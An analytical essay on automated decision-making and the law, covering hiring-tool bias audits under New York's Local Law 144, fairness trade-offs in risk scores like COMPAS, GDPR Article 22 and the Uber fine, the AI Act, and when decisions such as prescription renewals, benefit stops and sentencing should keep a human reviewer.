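New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the highest such share for any group. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

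This narrow standard compares how often the tool selects people, not how often it is wrong, and nobody reviews the applications again to check the tool's decisions. A tool could select men and women at the same rate while rejecting qualified women far more often than qualified men.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits and found 116. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had published any. Just over half of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. But many of the figures meant little:

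- In 83% of the audits, the auditors did not know the race or sex of some applicants.
- About one report in six used test data instead of real applications. One auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator.
- Employers may rely on data pooled from several companies, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

Missing data can change the result substantially. Suppose that in the example above, another 25 people applied and nobody recorded their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 40 of 125 women, and the impact ratio is 0.64. If they were all women and it selected them all, the ratio is 1.04. When Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The people with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group, but even if they were divided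 among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

An employer that publishes no audit may still be complying with the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these things.

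In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The staff also phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

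The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But it relied mainly on complaints, most phone complaints were apparently not reaching it, and rejected applicants may not know that a tool assessed them. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to start looking for violations that nobody had complained about. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts these audits and so gains if employers expect stricter enforcement. WilmerHale, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026), told businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

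### When error rates differ between groups

Much of the debate about errors by group began with an outside audit, *Machine Bias* (2016), in which ProPublica journalists compared the COMPAS risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant the same thing for both groups, because about six in ten of both the Black and the white defendants rated higher risk went on to reoffend.

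Both sides had their figures right. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) explained why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, using an identity that holds for any system that sorts people into two classes:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

Here *p* is the group's base rate, the share who will reoffend. PPV is the precision, the share of flagged people who reoffend. TPR is the detection rate, the share of reoffenders whom the system flags. FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the system flags.

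It follows from counting the flags in a group of *N* people. The system correctly flags TPR × *p* × *N* of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, so multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who will not reoffend gives the false-positive rate.

Suppose precision is 60% and the detection rate is 70% in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%.

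| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 47% | 20% |

No adjustment can make all three measures equal across the groups while the base rates differ and the system wrongly flags some people. Lowering the first group's false-positive rate to 20% at the same precision would mean catching only 30% of its reoffenders, compared with 70% in the second group. Better predictions narrow the gap. If precision rose to 90% in both groups and detection stayed at 70%, the false-positive rates would be about 8% in the first group and 3% in the second.

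The base rates may be wrong, because they come from arrest records. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will seem to reoffend more often.

Philosophers disagree about which of these equalities fairness requires. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden (2021) imagines two rooms of people, each person holding a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A system reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. In the first room, half the coins have an 80% chance of heads and half have 20%. In the second, half have 60% and half have 40%. On average, half the coins in each room will land heads. But the system wrongly predicts heads for 20% of the people whose coins land tails in the first room, and 40% in the second. Precision also differs, at 80% in the first room and 60% in the second. Nobody seems to have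 been treated unfairly, since the system used the best possible information in the same way for everyone. Hedden concludes that, of the usual statistical criteria, only calibration within each group could be necessary for fairness.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman gives more weight to errors. She argues that precision bears on what we should believe about a person, while the balance between false positives and false negatives bears on how we should treat them. If one group's errors are mostly wrongful detentions and another's are mostly wrongful releases, harm to the first group may count for less in the system. She treats such a difference as a sign, but not proof, of unfairness.

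Hedden's example shows that error rates can differ between groups even when the predictions are fair. But the example gives the true chance for each coin, whereas real risk scores only estimate it. The second room has more errors because its coins are harder to predict, but an office may find one group harder to predict only because it has collected less useful information about them. An auditor who finds a gap in error rates therefore has good reason to look for a cause, such as missing records or biased labels. If the gap comes only from different base rates, the office can still make false positives less harmful, for example by phoning people before it stops their payments.

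### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to deal with bias in Smart Check, a system designed to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation, before putting it into regular use. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the system learned from historical data, used 15 data points about each application, and passed flagged applications to an employee. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the city consulted academics, chose a model that people could interpret, and corrected it when early tests showed ethnic bias. The city also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project.

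The city then tried the system on live applications. It was still biased and no more effective than the city's caseworkers, so Amsterdam dropped it. The direction of the bias had apparently changed. The early version unfairly targeted migrants and men, and the later one Dutch nationals and women, according to *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post by Mark, a technology speaker.

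The city had corrected the bias by reweighting its training data, giving some past cases more influence than others. This can balance the errors on past cases, but the correction may be too strong or too weak if new applicants differ from earlier ones. Only a test on new applications can show this. MIT Technology Review (2025), which worked on the investigation, reports that the city released several versions of the model, along with data on how they assessed real applicants. Outsiders could therefore check the city's conclusion, which is hardly possible with most of New York's hiring audits.

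The city had set out to find a system that was fairer and more effective than its staff, and after the Smart Check pilot it had no good reason to think it had one. One failed pilot cannot show that a fair system of this kind is impossible, and the caseworkers' decisions may be biased too.

### Correcting cases and correcting systems

Huq objects that individual appeals can create more errors than they correct and may favour people with money and education. In his Psyche essay, he applies this to the statistical grades that replaced school exams during the pandemic in 2020. Suppose a model gives 100 students at a rich school and 100 at a poor school a grade that is too low, and 60 of the first group but only 10 of the second appeal successfully. This leaves 40 students with unfairly low grades at the rich school and 90 at the poor one. Students whose grades are too high have no reason to appeal,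 so if the model favoured the rich school, its students also keep that advantage.

Huq would therefore have reviewers examine the whole system. They would ask how many errors it makes, whether vulnerable people suffer more of them, and whether its designers could have done better with the technology available. He thinks a compulsory audit or an ombudsman would enforce this better than individual lawsuits.

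Michigan's experience largely supports him. Appeals settled only 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS years. When the agency reviewed the other 62,784, it reversed about 44,000 findings against people who had not appealed. But lawsuits can also address a whole system. In 2017, the agency settled a federal case over MiDAS. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) reports that the settlement codified the reforms the agency had made since it stopped using the computer to decide fraud cases.

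Individual complaints also help auditors find faults. HMRC's savings figures looked good while thousands of eligible families were losing their payments, and only phone calls from claimants revealed the problem. An office can make better use of complaints by recording the reason for each successful appeal and then searching for other cases with the same fault. If Michigan had done this, it could have reopened every case that relied on averaged wages once the first claimant showed that the agency had wrongly averaged hers.

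## What does the law reserve for human decision?

An audit usually finds a fault after it has cost people money. Some laws try to prevent this by requiring a person to take part in decisions. EU data protection law forbids many decisions that a machine makes alone, while Britain now allows most of them and gives people ways to challenge the result. The EU's AI Act will require that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. California will soon make employers look for other evidence before they dismiss someone mainly because of a machine's output.

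### The EU's ban and its exceptions

In 1978, France barred its courts from assessing someone's behaviour by automated processing alone, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied a similar rule to organisations generally. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have a legal effect, such as refusing someone a benefit, or a similarly significant effect, such as refusing an online loan application. Choosing which advert someone sees usually has no such effect.

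An organisation may still leave one of these decisions to a machine if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it
- the person has given explicit consent.

If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

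Europe's data protection authorities read the article as a ban on such decisions, which an organisation can break even if nobody objects. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view in 2023. The article's own wording, a right "not to be subject to" such decisions, sounds like an opt-out that people would have to claim.

An organisation cannot avoid the ban just by having someone approve whatever the machine recommends. The authorities' guidelines say human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". In March 2025, the Dutch authority published a draft on what this requires. According to the trade news site PPC Land, reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the system and must use that authority when a case calls for it.

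The 2023 ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could say that it only supplied scores, while a bank could say that its staff had made the decision. The ruling fits the earlier example of officers who accept 99 out of 100 recommendations, where the machine in effect decides the cases. But the court set no figure for "strongly", so it is unclear whether the ruling covers a landlord who considers a score alongside payslips and references.

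In February 2025, the court also ruled that an organisation must explain to people the procedure and principles it actually applied to them. If it thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must put that claim to a court or the data protection authority rather than simply refuse to answer.

### The Uber fine

The largest fine so far for breaking Article 22 is the €824.99 million that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026. The case began in 2020, when a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The group acted on behalf of 171 drivers (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

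The case covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, for example because they seemed to take needless detours or to accept trips they did not mean to complete. Drivers with low customer ratings could lose their accounts temporarily or, if the ratings stayed low, permanently. The Dutch authority found that no human took part in these decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. According to the European Data Protection Board, Uber has since stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

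Uber disputes the findings, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out the fraud suspensions and the other years, so it understates how many drivers the software affected. But if most suspensions were brief, that would be a fair argument for a smaller fine.

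The law allows a fine of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover, or about €1.78 billion for Uber. The actual fine is about 1.85% of turnover. Uber may never pay all of it, because according to PPC Land, courts have annulled or companies are challenging close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that authorities have announced.

Uber violated Article 22 because no person was involved in the decisions. The authority therefore did not need to show that any of the drivers were honest, or that Uber's staff would have made fewer mistakes. Uber would have violated the article even if its software had been more accurate than its staff.

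A related Dutch case concerned whether human review was good enough. Four drivers had lost their accounts after Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of them. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

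### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Article 22 would become a list of conditions under which automated decisions are lawful. The biggest change concerns decisions that are necessary for a contract. At present, an employer may struggle to show that an automated decision is necessary if a person could have made it just as well. Under the proposal, the decision could count as necessary anyway. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit.

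A study for the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposal to the case of the four drivers. According to Turki, the study concluded that Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers. The institute is not neutral in this debate, but the conclusion is plausible. Uber's argument would be stronger for suspending an account during a suspected fraud, when speed matters, than for removing a driver after a long run of low ratings.

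The proposal is not law, and EU governments seem to have been less keen on this part. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise between the governments appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a later draft that affirmed people's right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions.

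The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks can start only once the European Parliament also has a position (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Until the two sides agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies.

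### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act regulates how companies design a system, while the GDPR regulates the decision. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used for hiring, dismissal, credit and public benefits. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) notes that overseers must be aware of the system's limitations and of automation bias. Where appropriate, they must also be able to disregard, override or stop the system. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

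For most systems, the Act does not require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop may be enough. No one has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026) gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

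The AI Act also leaves out software that only applies rules people have written. A European version of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic, might well fall outside the Act. It could still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions made with or without AI.

### Britain's safeguards

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. An organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to leave a significant decision to a machine. Instead, it has to tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data remain restricted.

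The new articles treat a decision as automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" to meet this standard. According to Crick, the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. This is demanding, and an office might have to make reviewers judge each case before they see the output. The committee also recommended prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body, but neither has become law.

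### California's rule on dismissals

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers only discipline and dismissal but is more specific about what the reviewer must do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. SmarterArticles (2026) explains in *No Robo Bosses Act* that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records, examples of the person's work or interviews with witnesses. Employers cannot use the output if the reviewer fails to corroborate it or finds it misleading.

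The worker then receives a written notice, only after the decision, that the employer relied primarily on an automated system. She can ask for a description of the data it used. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill that required advance notice, objecting that it would burden businesses that used even harmless tools.

### One dismissal under each law

Suppose a warehouse uses AI software to monitor how long each worker's scanner is idle. One worker's scanner was idle for three hours because a conveyor belt broke, and the software recommends dismissing her. The employer could let the software dismiss her, or have a manager click "approve" without looking at anything else.

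| Law | The software acts alone | A manager only clicks "approve" |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR now | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Still automated, so the same rule applies |
| GDPR under the Commission's proposal | Easier to justify as necessary for the contract | Still automated, so the same rule applies |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Can be lawful if competent people oversee the system | Can be lawful, but the manager must be able to oversee it properly |
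| British law | Lawful with safeguards | Still automated, so the same safeguards apply |
| SB 947, from July 2027 | Unlawful | Unlawful if the employer relied primarily on the software |

The table covers only these laws, and ordinary employment law may also protect her. An EU employer must comply with both the GDPR and the AI Act once Article 14 applies, so meeting the AI Act's requirements would not excuse a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR.

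The laws also differ in when somebody is likely to learn about the conveyor belt. In Britain, the worker can explain it when she contests the decision, but by then she may have lost her job and some of her wages. In California, SB 947 requires a manager to look for other evidence before dismissing her, but not to ask her for an explanation. If he checks only her personnel file, which contains two old warnings about slow work, he may conclude that the software was right.

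### Reviewers in name only

In practice, a nominal human reviewer can be enough to exempt a decision from these rules, even though the law is not supposed to allow it. The GDPR's restriction applies if the decision was solely automated, Britain's safeguards if no human was meaningfully involved, and California's checks if the employer relied primarily on the machine. An employer can say that its manager considered every case, or that the software was only one of several factors. The AI Act does not depend on such a test, but a person who can override a system may still approve everything.

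In 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity "without input from supervisors". The company denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the system. Both statements could be true if supervisors rarely intervened. According to SmarterArticles, Amazon dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at a Baltimore warehouse in about a year.

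Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a review was real, because the employer holds the records. A high approval rate doesn't prove that the review was nominal, because the system may be very accurate. Uber drivers obtained some of their evidence by using their GDPR right to see their personal data. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber and another ride-hailing company, Ola, to disclose data and explain certain automated decisions. But Turki reports that the Commission's proposal could let companies refuse a worker's request for data if its purpose is to gather evidence for an employment dispute. That could make it harder for workers to prove that a review was only nominal, even if the definition of an automated decision stayed the same.

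California's penalties are also small, at most $500 per violation, and only public authorities can enforce the law. If each of the 300 dismissals in Baltimore had broken a law like this once, the penalties would have totaled at most $150,000. If a proper review takes an hour and costs $60, an employer that cared only about money would skip it unless the chance of a $500 penalty was above 12%.

Regulators can demand records that a dismissed worker may never see, such as those showing how long each review took and which files the reviewer opened. In 2027, the EU's data protection authorities will jointly examine automated decisions in recruitment, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*. The authorities could follow the Dutch court's approach in the case of the four drivers and require employers to prove that their reviewers had the information and authority to change a decision.

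## Which decisions should keep a human in the loop?

Lawmakers have mostly used the significance of a decision to determine whether it needs a human. Article 22 of the GDPR and its British replacement, for example, cover decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Other proposals depend on whether anyone can undo the harm or check the output, whether the question is one of fact or value, whether the decision-maker owes the subject a special duty, or whether a person would improve the result. Each of these criteria gives bad results in some cases.

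### How much harm a mistake would do

A decision may be better left to a machine even when a mistake would be grave. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, rejects the view that grave stakes require a person in the loop, because we already let machines trade stocks, decide on loans and drive cars. A public defibrillator is an even clearer example. It reads a collapsed person's heart rhythm to determine whether a shock is needed, and the bystander can't give a shock that it hasn't advised. A wrong answer could kill, but more people would die if untrained bystanders had to interpret heart rhythms themselves.

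Perhaps it matters more whether someone can undo the mistake, though reversing a decision does not always reverse the harm. Police can release a man the day after a false face recognition match, but he may already have lost his job. Waiting for a human to decide can also do permanent harm, as when a donated liver deteriorates during the delay.

Some frameworks sort systems into tiers by risk. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) recommends a human in the loop for medium and high risks, and a human on the loop for low ones. For example, a researcher would confirm the AI's choice of patients for a clinical trial, but would only supervise how it handles reports of minor side effects. This framework is stricter than the EU's AI Act, under which a human on the loop may be enough for most high-risk systems.

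Kandikatla and Radeljić also list financial fraud detection as a task that needs only supervision. That is reasonable when a bank blocks a card payment and texts the customer, but not when an office stops a family's only income on suspicion of fraud.

A deeper problem with risk tiers is that they assume adding a person makes a risky decision safer. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite Green's doubts about this and accept that human review can delay emergency care, but they still add human involvement as the risk rises. It would be better to demand stronger evidence as the risk rises, whether a person or a machine decides.

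People also care about more than risk. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) surveyed people about 100 tasks, using the factors of motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. Respondents seldom wanted AI to have full control and strongly preferred to lead with a machine's help. But opinions from 2019 are a poor guide to what people would accept now, and they don't show which arrangement makes fewer errors.

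### Facts for machines, values for people

The philosopher Scott Robbins argues in *What machines shouldn't do* (2025) that people have to settle what machines should decide at all before they debate meaningful human control, and that the debate has skipped this step. In his view, machines should not evaluate.

Robbins distinguishes description from judgement in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (2020). Labels such as "man" or "black bag" describe a camera image. "Suspicious" and "dangerous" mix description with judgement, and "bad" is purely a judgement. Robbins would let the machine report that a man is alone and loitering, and leave a person to decide whether that is suspicious.

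He gives four reasons:

1. Nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates.
2. Evaluating takes moral agency, which machines lack.
3. A machine that evaluates could change our values, and setting those is a human task. For example, police who work for years with a camera that labels people suspicious may adopt its idea of suspicion.
4. We judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and current AI cannot supply them.

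Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, develops the first reason. A biopsy shows whether a system was right to classify a mole as cancerous, but no such test shows whether it picked the best candidate for a job. Even if the person hired does well, she may have been a poor choice who got lucky, or a rejected candidate might have done better.

Robbins thinks software that explains an opaque model's outputs does not solve this. It can estimate how much each fact contributed to a decision, but nobody can check the estimate against the model's real workings. He compares using such software to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to anyone on the hiring committee.

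One objection is that descriptions and predictions contain values too. "Loitering" suggests that the man has no good reason to be there, yet someone waiting for a friend looks the same on camera. Somebody chose missed court dates as the outcome that a bail score predicts. Robbins could limit the machine to "has stood here for 12 minutes", but somebody would still have to choose which facts it reports, and a list of only the incriminating ones would lead most officers to the same conclusion.

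People also evaluate badly, and often inconsistently, as the insurance underwriters in *Noise* did. Robbins says a hiring committee can debate its criteria. But its members may give good reasons for a choice that really depended on the candidate's accent.

Auditors can test some aspects of an evaluation. They can't prove that a job candidate was the best, but they can check whether changing her name changes her score and whether the system gives the same answer twice. If the employer hires some people with low scores, auditors can also compare their job performance with that of the high scorers. Some evaluations, such as film recommendations, need neither a test nor a person's approval, even though nobody can verify that the film was the best one to recommend.

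Robbins is right that people should set the values, but that doesn't mean a person must evaluate every case. A hiring committee could decide openly that two years' experience is enough and have software apply the rule.

### When there is no best answer

Kozlovski also disagrees with people who would draw the line between personal and impersonal decisions. If a machine could correctly identify the best job for you, it would be odd to ignore its answer just because the decision was personal. And some impersonal questions have no objective answer, such as whether scarce health care should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most.

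He would keep people in charge of hard choices, where neither option is better but the two are not equal, as in Raz's choice between law and the clarinet. Data cannot reveal the right answer because there isn't one. By choosing, a person commits herself to a kind of life, so "we are not detectives but authors", and someone who lets a machine choose gives up that authorship. This is convincing for a person's own choices but less so for decisions about other people, because a claimant has no more authorship when an official chooses for her than when a machine does.

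Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that machines have particular trouble identifying hard choices, in which no option is better than the others but the options are not equal either. A self-driving car typically gives each possible path a single score, a weighted combination of safety, comfort, progress and other aims. One path always scores best, or several tie, so the software cannot detect a hard choice. Wang suggests giving a system several reasonable sets of weights and treating a choice as hard if they give conflicting results.

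For example, Wang describes one possible rule for allocating donor livers, which ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor. Suppose Ann scores 35 for urgency and is 400 km away, while Ben scores 30 and is 100 km away. If each 100 km subtracts one point, Ann gets the liver by 31 to 29. If it subtracts two points, Ben gets it by 28 to 27. If both penalties are reasonable, the choice is hard. It would still be hard if Ann's urgency score rose by half a point, although that increase would break a true tie.

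In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that machines should recognise hard choices and bring a person in. She thinks it is unrealistic to insist that machines only advise, since banks' algorithms have decided on mortgages for years. She also thinks nobody should settle a hard choice by flipping a coin merely because neither option is better.

But a surgeon woken at three in the morning is in a poor position to decide how much distance should count, and the next surgeon may decide differently. Wang describes a study that simulated hundreds of allocation policies, ruled out those that others beat, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. People then make the hard choice once, and the software applies it. A decision can also be too urgent to hand to a person. A car that returned every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous.

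### What a person would add

Susienka argues that doctors and judges may owe the people they make decisions about more than a correct answer. But a special duty can also be a reason to use an automated system. A doctor owes her patients the best diagnosis she can get, so if a system finds more cancers than she does, she fails them by insisting on reading every scan alone.

The most practical principle is to add a human reviewer if she would prevent more harm than she causes. This works for questions of fact, such as someone's birth date or whether a patient has a tumour, but not where people disagree about the right result, as they do about many prison sentences. A reviewer could also reduce total errors while treating one group worse.

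When the evidence does favour the machine, anyone who keeps a person in the loop has to justify the resulting harm or lost benefit. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a common objection to human control, that AI is often useful because it works faster than people or finds patterns they can't see. Requiring human approval may remove that benefit. If driverless taxis really cause far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a city that bans them should be able to explain what justifies the extra injuries.

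Suppose an office pays £25 to review each of 10,000 routine decisions, and the reviews prevent 50 errors that would each do £500 of harm. It spends £250,000 to prevent £25,000 of harm. The difference would pay for 7,500 hours of help for claimants at £30 an hour. The office might still prefer the reviews because claimants value having a person consider their case, but it should say so openly instead of claiming that the reviews are for accuracy.

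The duty to automate covers only the kinds of case on which the system has done better than staff.

### Three decisions compared

The table applies the six principles to three decisions.

| | Renewing a routine prescription | Stopping a benefit for suspected fraud | Passing a prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a mistake | Usually small, occasionally fatal | Severe for a poor household | Severe |
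| Can anyone undo it? | Often, if someone notices in time | The payment, but not an eviction | Not the time served |
| Can anyone check the output? | Mostly | The facts, but intent is harder | The arithmetic, but not whether it is just |
| Fact or value? | Mostly fact | Both | Largely value |
| Special duty? | Doctor to patient | Weaker, though the state owes a hearing | Judge to defendant |
| Would a person help? | Uncertain | Yes, if she contacts the claimant | No agreed measure |

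### Renewing a routine prescription

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression (*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026) and excludes high-risk drugs (Medical Economics, *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program*, 2026). The system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it (TechTarget, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). It checks the patient's identity and whether the drug might now be unsafe, and passes uncertain cases to a clinician.

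The state promised not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract with safety and privacy protections. As one safeguard, doctors review the output for the first 250 patients.

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, doctors would disagree with about 65 of the 720 renewals recommended per 1,000 requests. A disagreement could be about a dangerous drug interaction or only about whether to renew for 30 or 90 days, so evaluators should count these separately.

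The sample was small, and the doctors were Doctronic's own. They reviewed the system's recommendations instead of deciding separately, so automation bias may have raised the agreement rate. The state has begun an independent review. Doctors were still in the loop when these results came out, so the results do not show how the system performs alone. Even if doctors found no serious errors in 250 patients, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.2%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients without a serious error.

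Utah's medical board wants the state's AI prescription pilot halted (Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026). The clinicians in charge of medical licensing felt blindsided by it (Medical Economics, *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?*, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). By October, the experiment also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

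Anyone who stresses how serious a decision is, or a doctor's duty, will want a doctor to approve prescription renewals, partly because a renewal is a chance to notice that a patient has got worse. But a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for a doctor may have a stroke. Under Robbins's principle, a machine could probably check that the dose is unchanged and that no new drug interacts with the prescribed one, but not judge whether someone should stay on antidepressants.

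These views are compatible with dividing the work between the system and doctors. Once the evidence is good enough, the system could renew uncomplicated prescriptions for short periods and pass everything else to a doctor, including any renewal it would refuse. Patients would still see a doctor at set intervals.

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require that the system have access to the patient's existing health record, and compared the information available in the pilot with that available in ordinary renewals. That comparison is a fair way to decide whether the system is worse than current practice. But if a record would reveal failing kidneys, the system should have it, even if many doctors renew prescriptions without checking.

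### Stopping a benefit on suspicion of fraud

In the benefits example, 4,900 of the 6,700 people the system flagged were honest. Even someone who cares only about accuracy would therefore object to automatically stopping payments to everyone flagged. Respect for the claimants is another reason not to, because nobody had heard from them.

The rival views differ more about what the officer should do. On Robbins's view, the system should report, for example, that a claimant booked a flight abroad in June and that the records show no return flight, rather than label her suspicious. The officer can then ask whether she came home by road, as some of the families in Northern Ireland had. Fraud also requires intent, which travel records cannot show.

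Giving claimants a chance to reply before their benefit is stopped costs money. Suppose the benefit is £400 a month, claimants get a month to reply, and the office never recovers what it pays the 1,800 fraudulent claimants in that time. The delay costs £720,000 and spares 4,900 honest households a month without income, or about £147 per household. That seems well worth paying, though someone has to make that judgement.

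Those who hold these views agree that a machine may clear claims and restore payments without human approval if the office checks a sample for missed fraud, since a claimant has no reason to complain about being left alone. They also agree that an officer should contact the claimant before stopping her payments.

### Passing a prison sentence

The case for keeping a human in the loop is strongest in criminal sentencing. Sentencing means weighing punishment, public safety and mercy, which have no common scale, and nobody can verify that four years, for example, was the right sentence. The argument that machines make better decisions has little force if nobody can show that their sentences are better. Even Huq, who rejects a general right to a human decision, would keep machines out of moral judgements.

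A person need not decide every punishment. Many places fine speeding drivers a fixed amount on a camera's evidence and let them contest the fine in court. The facts are easy to check, the penalty is small, and legislators have already made the value judgement.

Leaving sentencing to humans also needs to be justified, because different judges can give similar offenders different sentences. Suppose two judges each sentence 50 similar burglars, one to an average of two years and the other to an average of four. The second group serves 100 more years in total because of who heard their cases. A machine could reduce this variation while leaving the decision to the judge. The judge would write down a provisional sentence, then the machine would show the range that other judges gave in similar cases, and the judge would have to give a reason for going outside it. The range should not be binding,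 because past sentences may have been too harsh or biased.

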